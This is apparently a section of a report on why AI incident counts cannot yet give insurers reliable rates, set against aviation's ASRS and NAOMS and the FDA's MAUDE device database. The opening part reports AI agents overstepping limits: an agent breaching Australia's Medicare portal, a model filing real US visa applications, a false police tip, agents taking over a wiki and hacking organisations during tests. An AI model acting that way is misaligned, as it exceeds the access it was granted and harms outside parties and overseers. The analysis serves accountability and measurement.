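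### Cases that companies found late

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page dates the event to 18 June. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September. OpenAI has since apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

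Anthropic took longer to find its incidents but less time to report them. The model behind the 20 visa applications was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but it used the real website when the copy failed to load. Curi and colleagues date one application to May and 19 to August, and the State Department processed none of them. Anthropic found the applications in late September, told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day.

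The same report covered a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer writes that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months.

| Case | Event | Who found it, and when | First known notice to an authority | Time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, within days | Law enforcement, by 16 July | About a week |
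| RubyGems | May | Outside researchers, who published on 11 September | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | More than three months without one |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, about a month before it told the government | Australian government, September | About three months |
| Philadelphia police tip | July | Anthropic, late September | Police, early October | Two to three months |
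| First visa application | May | Anthropic, late September | State Department, 8 October | Four to five months |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Anthropic, late September | State Department, 8 October | Five to ten weeks |

Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before anyone at the company knew about the incident, so legal reporting deadlines would have done little to shorten it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives companies 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A 15-day limit would have cut the delay by a few days at most in the visa case and about two weeks in the Medicare case. Companies could shorten the delays much more by searching their records more often.

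The delays also distort any count by date. A tally of publicly known cases on 31 August would have missed at least five that had already happened: the wiki, RubyGems, the Medicare portal, the police tip and the visa applications.

OpenAI's own list of cases has the same problem. In mid-September, the company disclosed further examples of what it calls misalignment, meaning unexpected actions by its models, and announced an internal framework for faster reporting. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. A chart of these cases by month would show a peak in early summer and then a decline. Some of that decline may be real, since OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach. But if cases often take three or four months to surface, many from July onwards would still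 have been missing from the list in October.

### The Commission's questions

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It first used that power the same month, when it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story.

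In November, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had asked how often the incidents had happened and how large their effects in the EU were, according to Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal investigations could open in December or January.

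A regulator with complete reports could count the incidents itself. The Commission had to ask, which suggests that it lacked both a full count and reliable information on which incidents affected the EU, even for two of the most closely watched AI companies in the world.

Other explanations are more innocent. Regulators sometimes ask for figures they already have, either to check them or to get a company's answer on record before an investigation. Many of the incidents may also have been too minor for the law to require a report, in which case the companies complied with it. In either case, an insurer could not use the formal reports as a count of incidents.

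The companies' replies may give a better count than the reports. They would still cover only two companies, and the spokesperson mentioned no question about how much the agents were used, so the replies would lack a measure of exposure.

### From cases to a rate

The visa case shows that an incident can go unreported for more than four months. But the cases cannot give an average delay, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered yet, whose delays are still growing.

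Comparing companies by their incident counts is just as risky. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had an AI agent search public documents for incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 from Anthropic's recent system cards (the safety documents that accompany its models), three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic's models may misbehave more than OpenAI's, or Anthropic may document more of the misbehavior it finds. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not disclose.

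In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests earlier in the year. It found these incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). This gives a rough rate of about one incident per 47,000 runs, but with only three events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

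The figure is useful to Anthropic but would be of little use to an insurer, because the incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests, where hacking is the task. A customer who uses an agent for bookkeeping faces a different risk. Anthropic also did not find every incident in the review. The first visa application dates from May, two months before Anthropic published these results, but Anthropic found it only in September. Anthropic either did not cover that kind of test in its July review or missed the application.

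Loss amounts are missing too. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised parts of its systems, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists, but did not give the cost in its disclosure.

The cases do not show a trend either. The number of known incidents rose quickly between July and October, and agents may have caused more incidents as they became more capable. But during the same months, companies were going through old test records, researchers and journalists were looking for more cases, and the White House began to demand disclosure. All of this probably raised the share of incidents that were reported.

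Voluntary disclosure worked well in several of these cases as a way to learn how individual failures happen. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident although it may not have been required to, and it later published a technical report and allowed a third-party investigation. Anthropic reported its visa applications and its false police tip although no law clearly required it to, and the authorities might never have traced either to an AI model. A law with a high reporting threshold would have produced none of these reports.

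That reply is weaker for anyone who needs statistics. The wiki and RubyGems cases became public because outsiders found them, and Google waited until a journalist asked. The disclosures also vary widely in detail. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in late July Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the breach, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026) notes that Anthropic has withheld the names of some affected organisations at their request. This makes its cases harder to match with other records.

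OpenAI has said that the field lacks standards for when and how to share such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* (2026). Until it has them, the share of incidents that gets reported will depend on each company's policy and on press attention. An insurer that set premiums by the number of disclosed incidents would charge the most to the companies that search hardest for incidents.

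## Voluntary confidential reports in aviation

In aviation, people regularly disclose mistakes that nobody else would have found. Since April 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers, who get some protection from penalties in return. ASRS is a popular model for AI incident reporting, and there are proposals for an AI version at NIST, the US standards institute. ASRS is good at finding hazards, but its reports can't be used to measure how often they occur. NASA later tried to measure this with a large survey of pilots, and the problems with that survey are at least as relevant to AI as the success of ASRS.

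### How ASRS works

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) reports that the United pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

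The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. According to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can report anything they think compromised safety. Accidents and crimes are excluded. If NASA receives a report of one, it forwards the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's name still on it.

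Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence against anyone. It also waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation it learns about in another way, if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the other conditions: the violation was inadvertent, it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought such a system could conceivably start without the waiver of penalties, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence.

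Two analysts read each report within five working days. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert to an organisation that can fix it. Analysts also group reports about the same event, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and code selected reports with a standard taxonomy. They remove names, companies and exact times, return the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

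Hooey gives an example of an alert's effect. A pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft with after-market winglets had oscillated in light turbulence. The FAA investigated, found about 40 similar incidents and began considering corrective action. One report was enough to start the investigation, and the FAA did not need to know the rate of wing oscillations.

NASA received 90,100 reports in 2014 and 106,087 in 2023. In 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement* put the upper range at about 126,000 a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 from their own reporting programmes. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) in its newsletter CALLBACK. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

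Most of these reports never reach the public. NASA assigns every report to a broad category, but FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share that enters the ASRS database at less than 20%, which at current volumes is at most about 25,000 reports a year. NASA does not choose them at random. In 2021, it was fully coding all reports about drones, hazardous materials and COVID-19 because the FAA had asked for special studies of these subjects. Drone reports are therefore probably overrepresented in the public database.

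### Why the counts are not rates

NASA's *ASRS Database Report Set Altitude Deviations* (2008) warns that the several thousand altitude deviations reported each year may be more than half of all those that occur, or only a small fraction. NASA therefore treats its counts as lower bounds. In its hypothetical example, 881 reports of track deviations in 1999, in which an aircraft strays from its assigned route, would mean that at least 881 occurred that year. Even this lower bound may be too high, because two pilots may report the same deviation and NASA does not check whether reports are accurate.

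The waiver of penalties also affects which events people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has broken a rule, possibly in view of a controller's radar, and so has a good reason to file within ten days. A pilot who notices a confusing runway sign but makes no mistake has much less to gain. *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance* cites Chappell (1994) for the point that people are less likely to report incidents when they don't need immunity. ASRS therefore probably receives a larger share of rule violations than of hazards that were nobody's fault. In the mid-1990s, Reynard found human error in more than 70% of reports, but this does not mean that 70% of incidents involved human error.

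The FAA thinks that people who report mainly to limit their own blame are becoming the exception as trust in the programme grows. This is good for safety but makes forecasting harder, because the mix of reports would change even if the mix of incidents did not.

Publicity can change reporting quickly. In 2006, pilots in Kentucky took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and crashed. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) then received a spike of reports about wrong runways. Pilots had probably become more alert to the mistake and more willing to report it, rather than more likely to make it.

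Falling counts are just as ambiguous. Reports to a similar voluntary programme for charter operators, run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several explanations, including the season, better training and lower participation, but the counts cannot show how much each contributed. ASRS totals are also hard to interpret because airlines now forward about 85% of the reports. If a large airline started or stopped forwarding them, the total would change even if people flew just as safely.

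ASRS reports also lack a measure of exposure, since nobody files a report about a flight on which nothing happened. Analysts can sometimes get this measure from traffic statistics. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a European voluntary system that received 0.35 reports of "level busts", in which an aircraft departs from its assigned altitude, per 10,000 flights in 2012. That is about one report on a summer day with 30,000 flights. The analyst who presented the figure was right to say there was "at least" one level bust a day, because dividing reports by traffic gives only the rate of reports, and the rate of events could be much higher.

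An insurer could not calculate even this rate of reports for a single airline from the public ASRS data. A typical record gives the month, a six-hour window and the type of aircraft, but not the airline. This confidentiality persuades pilots to report, but it also prevents anyone from matching their reports to an airline's flights.

### NASA's attempt to measure rates

In 1997, NASA began developing the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a survey that would ask a random sample of aviation workers what they had experienced. A pilot who would never file a report about a bird strike might still mention one if an interviewer asked. The sample would also include pilots who had seen nothing unusual, and every pilot would say how much they had flown.

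*Sample Surveys*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2009 assessment of NAOMS, compares the idea to the National Crime Victimization Survey. That survey interviews people in tens of thousands of households about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported to the police. Its estimates are similar to police counts for some serious crimes with high reporting rates, but can be quite different for others. Such a survey can provide an outside estimate of the share of incidents that get reported, which a database of reports lacks. American crime statisticians needed years of work, including a major redesign, to make their survey reliable.

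NASA planned to interview pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, but interviewed only pilots. The main survey, of airline pilots, ran from April 2001 to December 2004. NASA's contractor drew names from a public register of licensed pilots, and professional interviewers telephoned them. About 81% of the pilots they contacted took part, and the team analysed answers from nearly 20,000 airline pilots over three years. Participation was much lower in a later online test, in which only 128 of the 1,000 pilots invited responded.

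Interviewers asked how many times certain events had happened to the pilot during a recent period, such as bird strikes, engine failures and landings on an occupied runway. They also asked for the hours and flight legs flown in that period, where a leg is one takeoff and landing. This gives a rate directly:

event rate = events reported by the sampled pilots / legs (or hours) they flew

Flight legs are the better denominator for events during takeoff and landing, and flight hours are better for many events in flight. Two pilots on the same flight can both report the same event, but both also count the leg, so the duplication cancels out if all crews are the same size. But if long flights carry extra pilots, those flights are more likely to enter the sample, and an analyst would have to give them less weight.

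The recall period was harder to choose, because a longer one catches more rare events but gives people more time to forget or misdate them. The team chose 60 days after running memory experiments, but GAO found that the team made this decision only about a quarter of the way through the survey. Without further analysis, nobody could be sure that the early answers were comparable with the later ones.

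NASA never published a full analysis while the project was running. In January 2007, it handed an online version of the survey to the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union that did not plan to continue the survey as designed. The Associated Press had asked for the data under freedom of information law, but NASA refused, partly because it thought the results could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. The refusal caused an outcry in Congress in 2007, and NASA then released redacted data.

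The redactions made it harder to calculate rates. NASA had promised the pilots confidentiality, so it grouped interview dates by year and put flight hours and flight legs into broad bands. Analysts could no longer look for seasonal patterns or track changes in the months after a new procedure was introduced. GAO shared NASA's concern for the pilots, but pointed out that other agencies have ways to give approved researchers access to sensitive data. The National Research Council thought NASA should have dealt with the problem when it designed the survey.

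### Two verdicts on the survey

In March 2009, GAO reported that NASA had planned and designed the survey in line with accepted principles, and called it a successful proof of concept. GAO also found weaknesses in the sampling and the questions, and concluded that NASA could not restart the survey without revising it.

The National Research Council was harsher later that year, recommending that nobody use the public data to calculate rates of safety events or trends in those rates. The sample had too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few pilots of small ones. The team had looked for airline pilots in the register by selecting people with certain qualifications. In its own comparison, pilots who met these criteria had flown an average of 38 recent legs, compared with 69 for those who did not. Pilots also could not have known the answers to some questions without an analysis after the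 flight.

The answers themselves were worse. *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, another chapter of the Council's report, shows how a few implausible answers dominated many of the totals:

| Event | Events reported | Pilots reporting at least one | Pilots with unusually high counts | Their share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landed without clearance at an airport with an active control tower | 541 | 161 | 4 | 67% |
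| Tail strike on landing | 80 | 24 | 4 | 74% |
| Went off the edge of a runway | 350 | 33 | 11 | 97% |
| Landed while another aircraft was on or crossing the runway | 928 | 240 | 20 | 54% |

According to one pilot's answers, he or she landed without clearance 303 times in 60 days while flying fewer than 14 legs. Removing the four highest answers to that question would cut the estimated rate by two thirds. The exposure figures had similar errors, which make a rate look too low when they inflate exposure. Some pilots claimed 300 to 650 legs in 60 days, although the Council thought even 150 to 200 might be unlikely. Even in a large sample, a handful of typing errors can outweigh thousands of correct answers, because most pilots report no rare events.

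The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. GAO mainly judged whether a survey like this could work, and the Council agreed that sample surveys are a valid way to track safety events. The Council also closely examined the survey data, though only in redacted form, so its verdict matters more for anyone who wanted a rate from NAOMS.

NASA researchers Connors, Mauro and Statler (2012) stress in *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)* that they built the survey to detect relative changes over time, not to measure absolute safety. This is a reasonable defence, since a constant bias cancels out of a trend. But the Council doubted that all the biases had stayed constant. The attacks of 11 September 2001 may have abruptly changed how pilots judged events, and the mix of flights in the survey may have shifted.

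The reported rate of bird strikes rose over the survey period, and the increase was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the team left out the unusually low first quarter of 2002 and the unusually high last quarter of 2004. Leaving out the most extreme quarters is a harsh test, but a forecaster should hesitate to extrapolate a trend that fails it.

### Aviation data that do support rates

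The best aviation rates are calculated from accidents, because an airliner crash is hard to hide, investigators use a legal definition of an accident, and traffic statistics provide the number of departures or flight hours. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 101 airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, down 28% from 140 in 2024. If the number of flights had been the same in both years, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only 1% to 2% of the time. Air traffic did not shrink by nearly that much, so the accident rate must have fallen too, although a single year's drop does not establish a trend.

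Fatal accidents are so rare that their rate is slow to reflect new risks, so analysts look for more common events that might predict them. In *Measures of Aviation Safety and Sources of Data* (2009), the National Research Council warned that no such event had been shown to predict fatal accidents. Even changes in the rate of non-fatal accidents had not been shown to predict changes in the rate of fatal ones. This makes it harder to justify estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe from a count of near misses, since aviation had far more data to work with.

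Airlines can use flight recorders to measure the rate of less serious events. Many search the recorded data for defined events, such as an approach that is too fast. Software checks every recorded flight, whether or not the pilot noticed or wanted to report an event, so the same data give both the number of events and the number of flights. Recorders are also more accurate than memory. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance.

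Flight recorders do not show what the pilot was trying to do, and many small aircraft do not carry them. An airline can learn from recorder data that fast approaches are becoming more common at one airport, and from pilots' reports that a confusing new procedure is the reason.

An "ASRS for AI" would mainly provide the second kind of information. In 2026, some OpenAI employees reportedly knew for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki before outsiders made it public. A confidential channel might have warned other developers sooner. But the incentive to report would be weaker than in aviation. Pilots file reports partly to protect their licences, whereas AI engineers usually have no licence to lose and may worry more about their employer or a lawsuit. Many AI users would also not realise that anything had gone wrong.

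Such a system would not provide an incident rate, however many reports it received. To calculate one, AI developers would need something closer to flight recorder monitoring: logs of what their systems did, automated searches for defined events, and a count of all the runs searched. Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs was a small exercise of this kind. The searches would miss some events, but an analyst could estimate how many by checking a random sample of runs by hand.

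ASRS does badly on underreporting. Nobody knows what share of incidents it receives, and that share varies with publicity, incentives and the type of event. The ten-day limit at least gives reporters who want the waiver a reason to file quickly. ASRS does much better on consistent categories, because experienced analysts code the reports with one taxonomy and the coding is then checked. This is an advantage over having each company classify its own incidents, though the coding can only be as accurate as the reporter's account.

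ASRS is close to useless for actuarial models. It has no exposure data or loss amounts, and the public records do not name the airline. It also excludes accidents, which cause aviation insurers' largest losses. An underwriter could still read the reports to learn what to ask an airline about its training and procedures, but would have to set the premium using other data.

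## Mandatory manufacturer reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). MAUDE is the closest existing model for incident reporting under the EU AI Act, because in both systems the product's maker files the report. Device databases also matter to insurers of medical AI, because the AI Act leaves the reporting of deaths and injuries from AI medical devices to device regulators. MAUDE has helped to expose dangerous products, but too many reports are late, missing or misfiled for it to yield reliable incident rates.

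### Who has to report

A manufacturer has 30 days to report after it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The limit is five days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. The EU's device rules are stricter. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* gives their limits as two days for a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. These limits are close to those in the AI Act.

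Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days, according to the National Research Council. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

The event type in most reports is death, injury or malfunction. Many malfunctions are near misses, which the AI Act's reporting rules don't cover. A report also includes the device's model and lot number, several dates, codes for the device problem and its effect on the patient, and free-text narratives in which the manufacturer describes the event and its own investigation.

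The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the data are "not intended to be used" to evaluate rates of adverse events, follow changes in those rates or compare devices. MAUDE relies on passive reporting, meaning the FDA waits for reports rather than looking for events. The agency bases its warning on underreporting, inaccurate reports, unverified causes and a lack of information on how often people use each device.

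### How late the reports are

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how well manufacturers keep to the 30-day limit. They took the 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. For each one, they compared the date on which the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

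| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates are missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes reports with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. Manufacturers were late in reporting about 7% of deaths, 13% of injuries and 14% of malfunctions, so they seem to give deaths some priority. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

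Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records in connection with a March 2020 inspection, not from customer complaints. If that is right, the company's share is high partly because it searched its own records, which is also how Anthropic found many of its AI incidents.

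The true delays are longer than these figures suggest, because the study measures them only from when the manufacturer hears of an event. Late reports also tend to arrive in batches. Schneider describes a glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of all late reports in the study, or roughly 42,000. The FDA received all of them in the month the company issued a recall. During the pandemic, FDA guidance let manufacturers store some reports and send them later. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* found 2,080 dental implant reports that one manufacturer had apparently submitted in bulk. In June 2026, The Capitol Forum's *Maude Monthly* (2026) reported a backlog at Abbott, which makes the FreeStyle Libre glucose monitors.

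### A false decline at the end of the chart

Delays like these make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose that manufacturers learn of exactly 1,000 reportable events every month, year after year. At the rates Everhart and colleagues found for reports with usable dates, 840 of the 1,000 reports reach the FDA within 30 days, another 53 within 180 days, and 107 later than that. Suppose also that reports arrive at an even pace within the first 30 days and over the following five months, and that the last 107 take between one and two years. An analyst who downloads the database today and sorts the reports by the date on which the manufacturer learned of the event would see this:

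| When manufacturers learned of the events | Actual events | Reports in the database today |
|---|---|---|
| More than two years ago | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 181 to 210 days ago | 1,000 | 893 |
| 31 to 60 days ago | 1,000 | 845 |
| In the past 30 days | 1,000 | 420 |

Most analysts would know to drop the last month, but they would still see a fall of about 15% over two years if the number of events had stayed constant. If the number had grown by 10% a year, the 21% increase over two years would look like an increase of about 2%.

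Sorting by the date the FDA received each report avoids the false decline but creates false spikes. The 42,000 late reports on the glucose monitor would look like a sudden surge in events in the month of the recall, although the manufacturer had learned of the events earlier. Actuaries can correct for delays that follow a stable pattern, but batches that depend on a recall or an inspection do not follow one.

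### How many events go unreported

GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about problems with ten types of device during 1984. The hospitals described 1,176 problems, 99% of which had never reached the FDA. About half had not been reported to anyone outside the hospital, and problems that injured a patient were no more likely to be reported.

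The 99% figure is probably too pessimistic for serious harm today, because the survey covered the period before manufacturers had a duty to report and only 9% of the problems had injured anyone. But GAO expected the new duty to help only slightly, since manufacturers cannot report problems that hospitals do not tell them about. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) also found that only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to hear from had filed any reports in any given year since 1985.

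Congress tightened the reporting rules in 1990. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), manufacturers sent almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the four years before. Most of the increase probably came from the new law, since devices had surely not become four times as dangerous.

The FDA later built MedSun, a network of about 350 hospitals and other facilities, and trains two staff members at each one to recognise and report problems. According to a GAO update to its 1997 recommendations, the FDA received 0.045 reports per hospital before MedSun, whereas MedSun facilities each send about 7.5 a year. If the earlier figure is also annual, the rate rose roughly 170-fold. Some of the extra reports probably concern minor problems, so the increase doesn't measure how many serious events hospitals used to miss. Still, training two people per hospital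 seems to have had a far larger effect than the 1990 law.

Recent checks against independent counts are smaller, and some concern databases other than MAUDE. *Device infections related to cardiac resynchronization therapy in clinical practice* compared one university hospital's records with a national device registry. Of 171 patients who had a procedure for a type of heart implant, 59 had a major complication within a year, but the registry recorded only nine of these. It recorded none of the five deaths from device-related infections. If a hospital can leave that many complications out of a specialist registry, MAUDE probably misses a large share too, though the size of that share is unknown.

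### Deaths and staplers in the wrong place

A report that does arrive may have the wrong event type. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) used software to search MAUDE's narratives from 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". The search found about 290,000 reports, and reporters had filed 52% of them as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the rest and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. This implies about 31,600 deaths filed under other event types, or 17% of all the deaths identified.

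An analyst could correct for this by dividing the number of reports filed as deaths by 0.83, but the error varies between products. Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter* reports that 97 of 392 deaths (nearly 25%) of patients with MitraClip, a heart valve device, were filed as injuries or malfunctions. Misfiling deaths also affects safety directly, because deaths are the only event type for which the FDA routinely reviews every report.

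For two decades, millions of reports were missing from MAUDE. In the late 1990s, the FDA began letting some manufacturers report well-known problems in brief summaries, which it kept in a separate, non-public database. In June 2019, after an investigation by journalists, the FDA released 5.7 million of these reports. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counts 2.4 million on blood glucose meters and 2.1 million on dental implants. The database also included 176 deaths, 59 of which should have been excluded under the programme's own rules.

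Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, show how misleading the public data could be. In 2016, MAUDE showed fewer than 100 stapler injuries, while the FDA accepted nearly 10,000 stapler reports through the summary programme, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. Doug Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched MAUDE for stapler failures and found none, though he says every surgeon he has worked with has had staplers fail.

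Report counts also depend on the product category searched. For 2011 to 2018, the FDA counted nearly 110,000 stapler malfunctions and injuries, about 56,000 of them from the summaries. That leaves some 54,000 public reports, far more than the figure of fewer than 100 injuries in 2016 would suggest. This may be partly because the FDA's total combined reports on staplers with reports on staples, which experts told KFF Health News were two names for the same problem. An analyst who searched under one name could have missed most of the public reports as well as the summaries.

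The FDA replaced the programme with one that puts summaries of malfunctions in MAUDE, and 87% of device types are eligible for it. A summary of 156 events appears as a single entry, so counting entries undercounts events. Analysts can instead add up the field that records the number of events in each entry.

The categories are changing again. In March 2026, the FDA announced that a new system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE in May, though *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on MAUDE in July. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) warns manufacturers that the FDA will stop supporting some adverse event codes as part of the move. If reporters file those events under other codes, the counts for the other codes will rise even if the devices stay the same.

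### AI devices in MAUDE

MAUDE contains very few reports about AI. Babic and colleagues looked for reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI-enabled devices and found 943. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019 were about software-only devices.

A laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app together account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. In Babic and colleagues' breakdown by product code, the top four codes make up 82% of the reports, which does not support their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. By either figure, a rate for "AI devices" calculated from these data would mostly describe a few products. Babic and colleagues add that the manufacturers of these products may simply be more diligent about reporting.

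In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI-enabled devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers publish through 18 European regulators. Of the 41 devices with a European notice, only 16 also had a report in MAUDE. An insurer that searched only MAUDE would have found nothing on the other 25, though some of them may never have caused a reportable event in the United States.

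The reports that exist are often incomplete. The event date is missing from 32% of AI device reports, compared with 22% for devices in general. In 73% of AI device reports, there is no record of whether the person who first reported the problem was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The event location is missing from all AI device reports.

The event types are unreliable too. Both AI reports filed as deaths concern users of the glucose monitor, and neither narrative gives any sign that the device was to blame. A report filed as an injury describes a heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient, who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. An insurer of the software and an insurer of the analyst's employer would want to treat this case differently, but the event type doesn't show whether the software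 or the analyst caused the error.

The form has codes for software problems and incorrect output, so a manufacturer can report a single wrong reading by an algorithm. But many AI errors are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it predicts 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single case proves it, so no one has an individual event to report.

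The form also has no field for changes in the data. A tool tested on patients in New York may perform worse in California, where other chronic diseases are more common, or on patients older than those in its training data. Neither change counts as an adverse event. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months whether they have significantly updated the training data or changed the conditions of use. These reports would help an actuary decide whether past experience still applies to the current product.

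### Where MAUDE works

MAUDE is still useful to a regulator. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* notes that MAUDE reports are the most common source of information behind the FDA's device safety communications. MedSun reports have often been the FDA's first sign of a problem. Even a few reports can be enough to reveal a problem. MAUDE has only two for one AI-enabled system that monitors patients remotely, but both describe emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

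In data from Ren and colleagues, 14 of the 52 AI devices with a report in MAUDE were recalled (27%), compared with 29 of the 851 devices without a report (3%). Recalls may have led to some of those reports, because a recall can prompt a manufacturer to send reports it has been holding, as with the glucose monitor. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

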